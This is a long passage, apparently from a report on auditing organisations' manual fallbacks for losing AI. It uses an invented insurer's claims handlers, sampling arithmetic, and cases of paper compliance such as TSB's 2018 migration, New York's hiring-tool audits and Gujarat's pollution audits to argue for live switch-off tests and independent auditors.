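Governance item E is the most useful for an AI fallback. Auditors must assess whether the organisation has a process to "periodically validate the competencies required for resilience success" and to reassess the people in critical roles. The 2025 draft covered only the reassessment. The addition matters because an organisation has to decide what a role requires before it can test anyone, and a fallback handler must be able to decide claims without AI. The process could still measure the wrong thing. The draft guide's examples of evidence include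 training courses, conferences and professional certificates, none of which would show that a handler can still work unaided. A better example in the guide is a scenario test to find activities that only one person or a few people can perform. An auditor could use the same test to find activities that nobody can perform without AI.

The items on testing are weaker. Management must periodically test its crisis response, using scenario analysis and stress tests against a range of disruptive events. It must also test its continuity and disaster recovery plans, but the requirement's example of such a test is a "tabletop exercise", which is a discussion. The insurer could therefore comply without asking any handler to decide a claim.

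The introduction mentions "slow-building pressures" that are easy to overlook and can reduce an organisation's ability to adapt. This describes a gradual loss of skill much better than the definition of disruption in ISO 22301 does. The introduction creates no duty, but auditors must assess whether the organisation identifies and monitors emerging risks to its resilience. An auditor could cite the introduction to argue that these risks include fading skills.

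The requirement never mentions AI. The Chinese edition of the final guide, IIA's *组织复原力 专项要求 用户指南* (2026), mentions it only as an example of changing technology and as a tool for detecting cyberattacks. Yet in a survey cited in IIA's *Organizational Resilience* (2026), internal auditors ranked digital disruption, including AI, as a greater risk than business resilience. The requirement's general wording can cover AI, but it contains no reminder for auditors to consider it.

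In its reply to the consultation, IIA Nederland (2025), the Dutch institute, questioned whether the requirement added value and would have preferred guidance. That view is reasonable for a team that already tests its fallbacks, but a requirement is more useful to other teams because they can point to it when managers object to a test.

### Applying the requirement to AI now

An auditor doesn't have to wait until April 2027 to apply an item. In the draft guide's example, auditors examining how a company hires and keeps its staff discover a succession problem and must then apply governance item E. Similarly, an auditor reviewing the savings from the insurer's AI might notice that the manual team has shrunk from 50 people to 20. That is a resilience risk, so the auditor could apply the relevant items at once.

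The auditor would first ask whether the risk register includes losing every AI system that could triage claims. The inventory of critical software and services should list the AI, including any built into other products. The auditor can use the item on critical data to ask how handlers would reach customers' policies while the AI is off. The command structure should name someone with the authority to suspend the AI. One control item covers whether the necessary people would be available in a crisis and whether the budget pays for them, so the auditor can use it to ask directly about the missing 30 handlers.

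Another control item covers keeping a list of alternative suppliers. A second AI supplier would satisfy it, so an auditor who checked nothing else would miss a lack of people to do the task. The auditor should therefore make "no AI is available for the task" the scenario for every item in the test programme.

The IIA's examples suggest that many audits will consist mostly of reading documents. In its briefing for boards, auditors assess the governance of a wholesale market by reviewing board minutes, strategic plans and budgets. The final guide adds interviews with managers and checks on how the market handled past incidents, which is better evidence. Chambers proposes five questions to ask first, about the strategy, the map of dependencies, recent tests, suppliers and lessons from the last disruption. They are good questions, but an organisation could answer all five well without knowing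 whether its staff can do the work by hand.

### What to request, and how to check it

The table applies this to the model fallback clause for the insurer. In its last column, "re-performance" means the auditor repeats a piece of work or a calculation and compares the results.

| Element | Evidence to request | What it proves | How the insurer could stage it | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
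| Dependency list | Register of AI systems, contracts and software inventory | Someone looked for AI and found at least this much | Leave out AI features inside other software and chatbots on private accounts | Compare the register with invoices and network logs, then block AI during an exercise and see what stops |
| Staffing | Names, rosters and agency contracts | The insurer has assigned enough people on paper | List people who have left, or count the same people for two services | Match names to the payroll and to other services' lists, then phone 20 of them on a Sunday evening |
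| Skill | Test scores from the past 12 months | These people passed that test on that day | Use easy cases, coach staff on the answers or delete the failures | Choose the people and the cases at random and watch the test |
| Data access | Access rights, forms and screenshots | Handlers have permission to open the records | Take the screenshots while the AI is running | Ask a handler to open ten claims while the AI and its supplier's other systems are off |
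| Authority | Signed delegation and duty roster | The board has given named people the power to stop the AI | Sign the letter but expect staff to phone a director first | Interview the duty manager alone, and check the logs of past suspensions for delays |
| Exercise results | Report, staff list and follow-up actions | An exercise took place and someone wrote it up | Bring in extra staff, leave the AI on or omit exercises that managers cancelled | Attend the exercise, or recalculate the backlog from the time stamps on the claims |

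A document can still be enough to prove a failure, though good results need a second source. If the roster has only 20 names, the auditor can record a nonconformity without testing anyone.

System logs are useful because few managers think to stage them. At 30 urgent claims in an eight-hour day, a handler spends about 16 minutes on each. If the log of an exercise shows a handler deciding a claim every two minutes, the handler was probably still using the AI or not reading the claims. But a log covers only what the system records, so it will not show that a handler used a chatbot on a phone.

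Interviews work best when the auditor chooses whom to interview. People tend to say yes when asked "Is there a manual procedure?" Asking a handler to open the procedure and show what happens next takes a few minutes longer, but the response is much harder to fake. If a duty manager has to ask a colleague where the off switch is, this also shows that the manager lacks the authority in practice to turn the system off.

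An auditor should be wary of checking the six elements separately and adding up the passes, because the fallback needs all of them at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding on the day, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. A live switch-off tests the elements together, so it deserves more weight than any other item in the table.

### How many people to test

Auditors usually test some of the staff and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a share p of a large pool of handlers would fail a test of working without AI. If the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance that all n pass is

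(1 − p)^n

With 20 handlers and a failure rate of 14%, that chance is 0.86^20, or about 5%. So if more than 14% of the pool would fail, an auditor would see 20 straight passes less than one time in 20. In statistical terms, 20 passes show with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the pool would fail. The general formula for this limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and a good approximation is three divided by the number tested. The table also shows how much a single failure raises the limit.

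| Handlers tested | Share who could still fail if all pass | Share who could still fail if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The same number of tests shows more when the pool is smaller. The insurer needs about 80 handlers to have 50 on duty every day. If the auditor tests 20 of the 80 and all pass, at most nine of the 80 could fail, at the same level of confidence. Nine failures would leave the insurer five or six handlers short on an average day. The backlog of urgent claims would then grow by about 170 a day and reach the limit of 4,500 after 27 days, but the model clause requires the insurer to last at least 30. If the auditor tested 60 of the 80 and all passed, at most two could fail, and the insurer would comfortably last 30 days.

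The clause already requires the insurer to test every handler each year, so the auditor retests a sample only to check whether the insurer reported its results honestly. If the records show 80 passes but three of the 20 handlers the auditor retests fail, the auditor should stop relying on the records and test everyone.

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor chooses who is tested. If managers suggest the 20 people, the auditor learns almost nothing about the other 60 from 20 passes. Absences can cause the same problem, so when managers report that three of the chosen handlers are on leave, the auditor should test those three later and not accept substitutes.

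An auditor can test 20 people together in two hours, in one room with their phones outside, and mark the tests afterwards against known answers. Testing them one at a time would take 40 hours, longer than an entire four-day certification audit. The planted-error tests used to measure unaided skill would suit this format well, though a two-hour version gives only a rough score for each person.

Random sampling also relies on handlers failing independently of one another. If all 80 handlers look up policies in a database that the AI supplier runs, each may pass the test on a normal day, but all of them would fail during an outage at the supplier. Testing more handlers would not reveal this unless the auditor had the database switched off too.

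### What an audit cannot show

Auditors mostly cannot inspect the supplier's model. APRA found limited evidence that large Australian firms' contracts with AI suppliers dealt specifically with audit rights or changes to the model. It also found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations. Certification auditors have little reason to visit the supplier, because under IAF's rules for quality and environmental audits they examine how the client controls outsourced work and need not audit the supplier's management system.

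An auditor who cannot explain why a model failed can still test the fallback by checking whether people notice the failure and can take over. Not knowing the cause is a bigger problem when judging how often people will have to take over.

Auditors also cannot inspect future skill. A test in March shows what a handler could do then, but by December the same person may have gone nine months without deciding a claim unaided. Auditors can check predictors of skill, such as how many claims each handler decides without AI every month and how many experienced people are leaving. If those figures are getting worse, a good test score should carry less weight and the next test should come sooner.

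Nobody can inspect how people will behave in an outage that lasts for months. The auditor can extrapolate the trend from a two-week exercise, but some problems may appear only later, when handlers resign or other departments want their borrowed staff back. The auditor should tell the board what period the evidence covers, such as "tested for 14 days, estimated for 30", and report anything longer as unknown.

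Undeclared use of AI is hard to find because the people who know about it have a reason to keep quiet. APRA was concerned about staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the firms relied mainly on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical means of preventing it. Network logs will catch some of this use, but not when staff use AI on their private phones.

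Auditors can estimate the rest with a survey that lets staff answer without incriminating themselves. They ask staff whether they have used an unapproved AI tool for their work. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. About half the staff will answer yes because of the coin. If 65% answer yes, the other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share of users is roughly 30%, and the auditor cannot tell who they are. With only 80 handlers, the estimate could easily be out by ten percentage points or more, but it would be enough to distinguish a rare habit from a common one.

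### Auditors without AI skills

Many of the internal audit and risk functions that APRA examined lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially systems that acted on their own, made decisions automatically or helped to write code. As a result, they often checked AI after the firm had already started using it. APRA now expects internal auditors to have the technical ability to assess such systems independently.

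APRA also criticised the firms for checking AI with samples taken at a single point in time, which it considers a poor method for models that change and get worse. Few of the firms monitored their models continuously. APRA again gives no numbers, but smaller organisations are unlikely to have more specialists than the large firms it examined.

The shortage of AI skills hinders audits of a fallback less than audits of a model. To judge whether a claims handler decides well without AI, an auditor needs to understand claims. An experienced handler from another company could help, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows technical experts to join a certification team. Their time does not count towards the required auditor days, however. The auditor needs technical skill mainly to find AI inside other software and to confirm that it was off during an exercise.

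APRA's objection to occasional samples also applies to people, because their skill fades between tests too. An annual audit could miss eleven months of decline if it tests a claims handler on a good day. Internal auditors could instead check a few figures every month that the insurer's systems already hold, such as the number of people on the fallback list and the number of claims each has decided without AI. A sudden change would be a reason to visit early. Certification auditors cannot check every month, but they could ask to see the monthly figures at each surveillance visit.

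### When the auditors use AI themselves

Auditors also buy AI tools. Optro, for example, describes its audit and compliance software as "agentic", meaning that it carries out tasks with some independence. Such tools could improve audits of a fallback. A person might check 20 claims from an exercise, whereas software can check all 15,000 urgent claims from a ten-day switch-off and list every one that somebody decided suspiciously fast. This would eliminate sampling error for questions that can be answered from the logs.

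Auditors also have to judge whether evidence is genuine. Suppose the insurer uses a language model to write its continuity plan and the auditor uses a similar one to review it. The plan will probably be fluent, complete and in the expected format. It may also contain a mistake that the review misses, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answer. Nor will the review show whether the handlers named in the plan can open a claim when someone asks them to.

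An audit team can come to depend on AI just as a claims department can. If software summarises every file, junior auditors get little practice at spotting a roster that doesn't match the payroll. And if the insurer and its auditors use the same supplier, an outage could stop both. The auditors might then be unable to work when the board urgently needs them to tell it whether the manual service is safe.

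A head of internal audit could deal with this by treating the audit team as another service that needs a human-operable fallback. The team could do at least one audit a year without AI, preferably an audit of a fallback. Its head could also plant a few flaws in an old audit file, such as a handler who left the company in January but appears on the March roster, and compare how many the auditors find with and without AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certification bodies to evaluate each auditor's performance on site from time to time, and they could ask the auditor to work without AI that day.

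## Paper compliance: how often checks miss an empty plan, and what makes them work

Paper compliance means meeting a requirement in documents while lacking the capability it describes. An auditor who knows how to test a fallback may have little reason to do it, because the organisation often chooses the auditor and would usually prefer a quick audit with a good result. Paper compliance also occurs in pollution control, banking and hiring, and in each someone has gone back to find out what the original checks missed.

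### Why an empty plan can last for years

A continuity plan costs far less than the capability it describes. A manager at the invented insurer could write a plan for 50 claims handlers in a week, but keeping the extra handlers would cost about £2.35 million a year. Customers would notice no difference on an ordinary day, because the AI sorts their claims either way. If the insurer loses its AI for a damaging length of time once in 20 years on average, a manager who stays four years has about an 81% chance of leaving before it happens.

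The insurer also picks and pays the certification body that audits its plan. A certification body that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. It still has some reason to be strict, because accreditation bodies check its work and a scandal would hurt its reputation. But nobody is likely to discover that 30 handlers are missing until the insurer needs them.

Paper compliance can happen even when everyone is honest. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing is a ritual that reassures people. Auditors cannot inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect the systems that control it, and organisations respond by producing records that suit an audit. At the insurer, an auditor might confirm that managers held their yearly exercise, wrote a report and closed every action in it, even though no handler had decided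 a claim without AI. Power interprets how auditing spread, mainly in Britain, and does not measure how often audits fail.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and recovering from nuclear war, and calls them "fantasy documents". The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they borrowed from events that seemed similar, and the plans mostly served to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. An insurer would do much the same if it reused its plan for a three-hour computer failure as its plan for losing AI permanently.

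Clarke chose disasters for which a working plan may be impossible, so these cases cannot show how many ordinary continuity plans are fantasies. Clarke also accepts that planning can work when organisations have experience to draw on. Experience doesn't guarantee this, since hospitals have plenty of experience of computer failures, yet their staff sometimes have no downtime procedure or don't follow it. But while nobody can rehearse a nuclear war by having one, an insurer can get the experience it needs by switching its AI off for a day. Clarke's argument therefore supports holding exercises rather than giving up on planning.

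An exercise report can also be a fantasy document. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, extends Clarke's idea to official reports on disasters in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009). These reports often list "lessons learned" with little sign that anyone has learned them. An auditor who finds the same recommendation in three annual exercise reports should probably suspect that the organisation hasn't learned the lesson.

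### What studies of certificates have found

Most research on management system certificates concerns ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Some of it finds gains. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 major US sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others.

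Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run ones may be more likely to do so. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this and still found a benefit. Levine and Toffel matched companies on characteristics such as size and industry, but matching cannot account for unrecorded differences, such as the quality of managers.

Other researchers have found certified organisations that do little of what the standard requires. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). All had passed an audit, but they varied in how closely they followed the standard in daily work. They followed it more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failure. In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Olivier Boiral compares some certified organisations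 to students who cram for an exam and forget the material afterwards.

These findings are compatible, because firms can gain on average even if many of them gain nothing. They also suggest that continuity certificates are more likely to be empty than quality certificates. A manufacturer's customers discover faulty products within weeks, even if it is certified, whereas an insurer's customers may go ten years without learning anything about its fallback.

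No published study seems to have tested whether organisations with an ISO 22301 certificate recover better from disruptions than similar organisations without one. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as APRA's finding that few of the large Australian firms it examined had tested an exit from a critical AI provider. Researchers could study the question directly using the Workday outage of November 2026, which hit about 11,500 businesses at once, by comparing how soon certified and uncertified businesses managed to pay their staff. They would have to allow for the possibility that better-prepared businesses are more likely to seek certificates.

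### TSB accepts its supplier's word

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. It had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and could have continued until 2024. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted TSB to use a version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, SABIS, would build and run. Once TSB had transferred its data, moving back to the Lloyds systems would be practically impossible, so the bank was giving up a working alternative.

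TSB had many checks in place. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes board committees, a risk team, internal auditors and outside consultants. Before the move, managers prepared a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. It included each business function's statement that it was ready, and opinions from the risk team and internal audit.

The assurance about SABIS was much thinner. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to say it was confident that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. It also mentioned confirmations that it had received, or expected to receive, from its critical suppliers. TSB's IT function then attested that the bank could rely on the letter. The PRA found that the letter and the confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". The suppliers had added caveats, and TSB did not check whether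 SABIS had examined their statements critically.

The new platform ran in two data centres at once. TSB had planned to test them working together, but in the last few weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Staff saw no risk in this, so they made the decision informally, did not document it and did not refer it to senior managers. The final test report arrived the afternoon before the board met.

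Customers then had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Errors in how the two data centres worked together caused some of the failures. TSB improved some services within three days, but other problems continued for months. Smaller failures had given the bank some practice, but it had never properly rehearsed one of this size with SABIS and its suppliers.

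TSB's internal auditors had carried out many reviews, but some were narrow in scope and others were valid only for the day of the review. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that anyone had specifically discussed these limits with the board at certain crucial moments. A board that receives 972 pages can easily miss a sentence about what the auditors did not check.

The two UK regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022, more than four and a half years after the failure. According to the Bank of England, the fines would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) says TSB also reportedly paid customers about £32.7 million in redress. The regulators penalised the bank for poor planning, testing and oversight of its supplier, so a firm cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier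 for the technical mistakes.

TSB was replacing one computer system with another, and its staff had no old way of working to return to. But an insurer could easily make the same mistakes with AI. It might accept a letter from its AI supplier saying that a backup model "will be available", or test its handlers and phone lines only separately. TSB's case also shows that several layers of checks can all depend on the same unverified statement.

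### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, and to post a summary online. The law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It does not require a tool to achieve any particular result in the audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted audits and 13 (3%) had posted notices telling applicants about the tool. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law by not posting audits, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement, overrule it or count for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. The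 paper calls this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can never show that it didn't.

Some employers may have kept their audits private, because evidence of bias could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits may therefore be the more favourable ones. Nearly all the results in the 2024 study were above 0.8 on a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

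For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Many of the 116 lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. If the tool in the example had also rejected 20 women whose sex the employer had not recorded, the true ratio would be 0.67. The researchers also found employers and auditors replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address, and the city kept no central collection.

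*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants to keep a client could make reasonable choices that all favour the client.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

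The agency fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with these audits, write that the law allows the agency to look for such violations, while *Null Compliance* argues that it does not. The agency has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so enforcement may get stricter.

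A rule on AI fallbacks would have the same weakness if each firm decided privately whether it relied on AI. The regulator couldn't tell a firm that had no fallback from one that didn't use AI. It could avoid this by making every firm file a declaration of whether it uses AI in any important service. A false declaration would then be a breach that the regulator could prove. This would work better in finance than in New York's hiring market, because financial supervisors can demand a firm's internal records.

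### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the auditors' incentives, and described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They chose about half of 473 plants in two regions at random and applied new rules to them for two years.

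| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None, as far as the auditors knew | An unannounced recheck of a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

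A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors were usually paid 24,000, so they would often have lost money by taking all the measurements, and some probably invented them.

Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. At plants under the ordinary rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

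About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. About 57% of readings at the other plants were within the legal limit. The share was less than three percentage points higher at the plants with reformed audits, a difference that could be due to chance.

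The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The heaviest polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. The old system already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports, but these safeguards had clearly not been enough. Forcing companies to change auditors every few years is therefore unlikely to solve the problem while companies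 still choose their own auditors.

The experiment's findings apply best to checks that produce a number. A second auditor can retest 20 claims handlers just as a college can retest a plant's waste water. An opinion that a continuity plan is "adequate" is harder to recheck, since two honest auditors might disagree. The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, whereas an organisation can give up its ISO 22301 certificate if the audits become too strict. Even in Gujarat, around 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not significantly change that.

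### Random inspections of workplaces

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect to find danger, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones could make inspections appear to cause injuries. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even comparisons that try to correct for such differences can be highly inaccurate. California also picked some workplaces for inspection at random, which gave researchers a fair comparison.

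In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs at the inspected workplaces. The researchers found no damage to the employers' sales, credit ratings or survival, and no effect on jobs or wages.

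Levine and Toffel's study of ISO 9001 found that injury rates fell slightly but total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so this is weak evidence about certificates in general. But it is a reason not to assume that a well-documented management system also makes an organisation better at things auditors don't check.

The California inspectors were public employees with the power to fine, and the employers did not choose them. A financial supervisor who visited an insurer to watch handlers work without AI would be in a similar position, but the visit might have less effect. An inspector who sees a missing machine guard can order the employer to fit one that week, whereas an insurer may need 12 weeks to recruit and train a handler. Employers also save money every year when fewer workers get hurt, while an insurer gets no such saving from its fallback in a year when the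 AI keeps working.

Supervisors could copy the design to find out how well such visits work. They could require a randomly chosen half of a group of insurers to run a switch-off exercise, then a year later have handlers at all the insurers take the same test without AI. This would cost little more than the exercises themselves and would give regulators better evidence on continuity checks than any study so far.

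### Choosing and rechecking the auditors

A regulator could assign auditors to test firms' AI fallbacks and pay them from a fee on all the firms it supervises. UK financial regulators can already appoint an outside expert to review a firm and recover the cost from that firm. An assigned auditor would know less about the firm at first, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex. The regulator would also have to pay enough for a real test, since an auditor with only one day would still have to rely on documents.

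This would be harder for ISO 22301 certification, because organisations buy it voluntarily. Accreditation bodies could assign auditors, but certification bodies that compete for clients would probably resist. A health authority or large company that requires certificates from its suppliers could insist on choosing the auditor itself. That would fit Christmann and Taylor's finding that customers' attention matters.

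Rechecks need less reorganisation. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked by a second auditor, an auditor who wrongly passes one insurer has an 80% chance of escaping a recheck, but one who wrongly passes ten has only an 11% chance of escaping rechecks entirely. Rechecks therefore work well against auditors who are often lenient, provided that those auditors lose more from being caught once than they gain from lenient work.

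The second auditor could not repeat a ten-day switch-off exercise each time, because it would take another 500 days of the insurer's staff time. But the auditor could choose 20 handlers, test them on new cases, and recalculate the backlog from the logs. This should happen within a few weeks, before anyone's skills fade, so that a large difference between the two audits' results would point to a poor first audit.

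### Exercises without warning

Boiral's comparison with cramming suggests that organisations may prepare for an audit and then relax. In Gujarat, plants knew when their auditors would come, but not when the colleges would recheck the readings.

Notice for a switch-off exercise should be shorter than the time the organisation would need to create a temporary fallback. If an insurer needs 12 weeks to recruit and train claims handlers, six months' notice would let it build a team for the test and dismiss them afterwards. With two weeks' notice, it would have to use the people it has. It could still borrow trained handlers from another company, so the auditor should check everyone who takes part against the previous month's payroll.

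Two weeks' notice is also long enough to avoid a public holiday or a product launch. A supervisor could therefore set a short notice period for most exercises and limit unannounced ones to small tests that affect a tenth of claims. The insurer could fairly object if an unannounced test delayed help to a family in danger.

### What senior managers sign

TSB's managers signed attestations before the migration, so a signature alone is weak protection. They covered whether departments were ready, and the attestation on SABIS relied on a letter that was partly about the future. A more useful attestation would make factual claims that someone could later prove false. For example, an insurer's head of claims might sign a statement that "50 named handlers decided all urgent claims from 3 to 12 March with the AI off", and attach the logs.

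Personal penalties could make managers read what they sign. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO*, Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was accountable for the bank's IT continuity planning and responsible for its relationship with SABIS in the UK. The regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its outsourcing adequately, FX News Group reports in *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. But the rules on personal responsibility were already in force before the bank's migration and did not prevent it from going wrong.

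Attestations can also spread paper compliance down through an organisation and to its suppliers. A head of claims who fears a fine may ask ten team leaders to sign similar statements, and each of them may ask a supplier for a letter. The regulator could discourage this by accepting only test results as evidence of reasonable steps.

### Publishing the results

New York's experience suggests that publication does little when employers decide whether to publish, where to put the report and when to delete it. A regulator that wanted firms to publish fallback tests should collect the results itself, in a standard format, and keep the old ones. Each entry could state how long the AI was off, what share of the normal workload people completed, and who chose the auditor. Customers could then compare insurers, for example, by whether they had tested their fallback for ten days or only discussed it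 in a meeting.

Most policyholders would never read published audit results, but large customers, journalists and competitors might, and they could put pressure on firms with poor results. Publication would also give firms a stronger reason to want a good result, so those that choose their own auditors might press them harder for one. A detailed report could also help an attacker, for example by revealing that an insurer has no fallback at weekends. Regulators could publish the overall result and withhold such details until the firm has fixed the problem.

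### Consequences that firms expect

Firms in Gujarat had asked a court to scrap the audits, partly because the regulator was not acting on the results. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use. Each problem made the other worse, since auditors had little reason to be accurate if nobody acted on their reports. Better auditors and real consequences therefore have to be introduced together.

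A large fine imposed after a disaster is a weak incentive. TSB's fines and redress came to about £81 million. If the insurer faced the same cost, spending £2.35 million a year on handlers would pay for itself only if it prevented such a failure at least once every 35 years. Outages may well be more frequent than that, but a manager on a four-year contract could reasonably bet against one. Lost customers would add to the cost, though many would have no better insurer to switch to if every insurer had lost its AI at once.

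Penalties for failing a test would come much sooner. The simplest is to limit how much work the insurer may give to AI until it passes, which immediately makes it expensive to lack a fallback. The limit should be stricter for larger shortfalls. If the regulator acted only in extreme cases, as in Gujarat, an insurer that needs 49 handlers would probably hire more if it had 20, but might not bother if it had 43. Even that would be a large improvement, since most of the danger comes from firms with almost no fallback.

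Severe penalties make a false pass more valuable, so a regulator that raises them while firms still choose their auditors could get more good reports without any increase in the number of handlers. The regulator should also treat a firm that reports its own failure more gently than one that hides it, or managers will avoid hard tests.

### The objection that more audit means more paperwork

Power's argument applies to remedies as well. Organisations may respond to each new check by creating another record, and staff would then fill in forms when they could be practising. TSB already had several layers of review. More paperwork would not have helped, but testing both data centres might have revealed some of the faults.

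The cost of a check depends on what staff have to do. Testing 20 of the insurer's handlers together for two hours takes five days of staff time, worth about £1,100. A ten-day live switch-off takes 500 days, or £110,000 before the cost of clearing any backlog, which is less than 5% of what the extra handlers cost each year. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 a plant and brought a benefit of $7,300 from lower pollution.

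Regulators could offset some of this burden by asking for fewer documents. An insurer that has run its claims service without AI for ten days, observed by an auditor it did not choose, has little need for a long description of how it would do so. It would still need a short procedure for staff, a list of names and the logs. Auditors who now spend a day reading the plan could spend that day with the claims handlers.

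The objection is strongest for small firms. An insurer with only two trained handlers might lose one of them for a day to each audit, and fees for assigned auditors could exceed the cost of training the handlers. A supervisor could instead test a random tenth of small firms each year, with a short exercise and no advance paperwork. Each firm would go ten years between tests on average, so the consequences of failing would have to be serious enough to keep firms prepared between tests.
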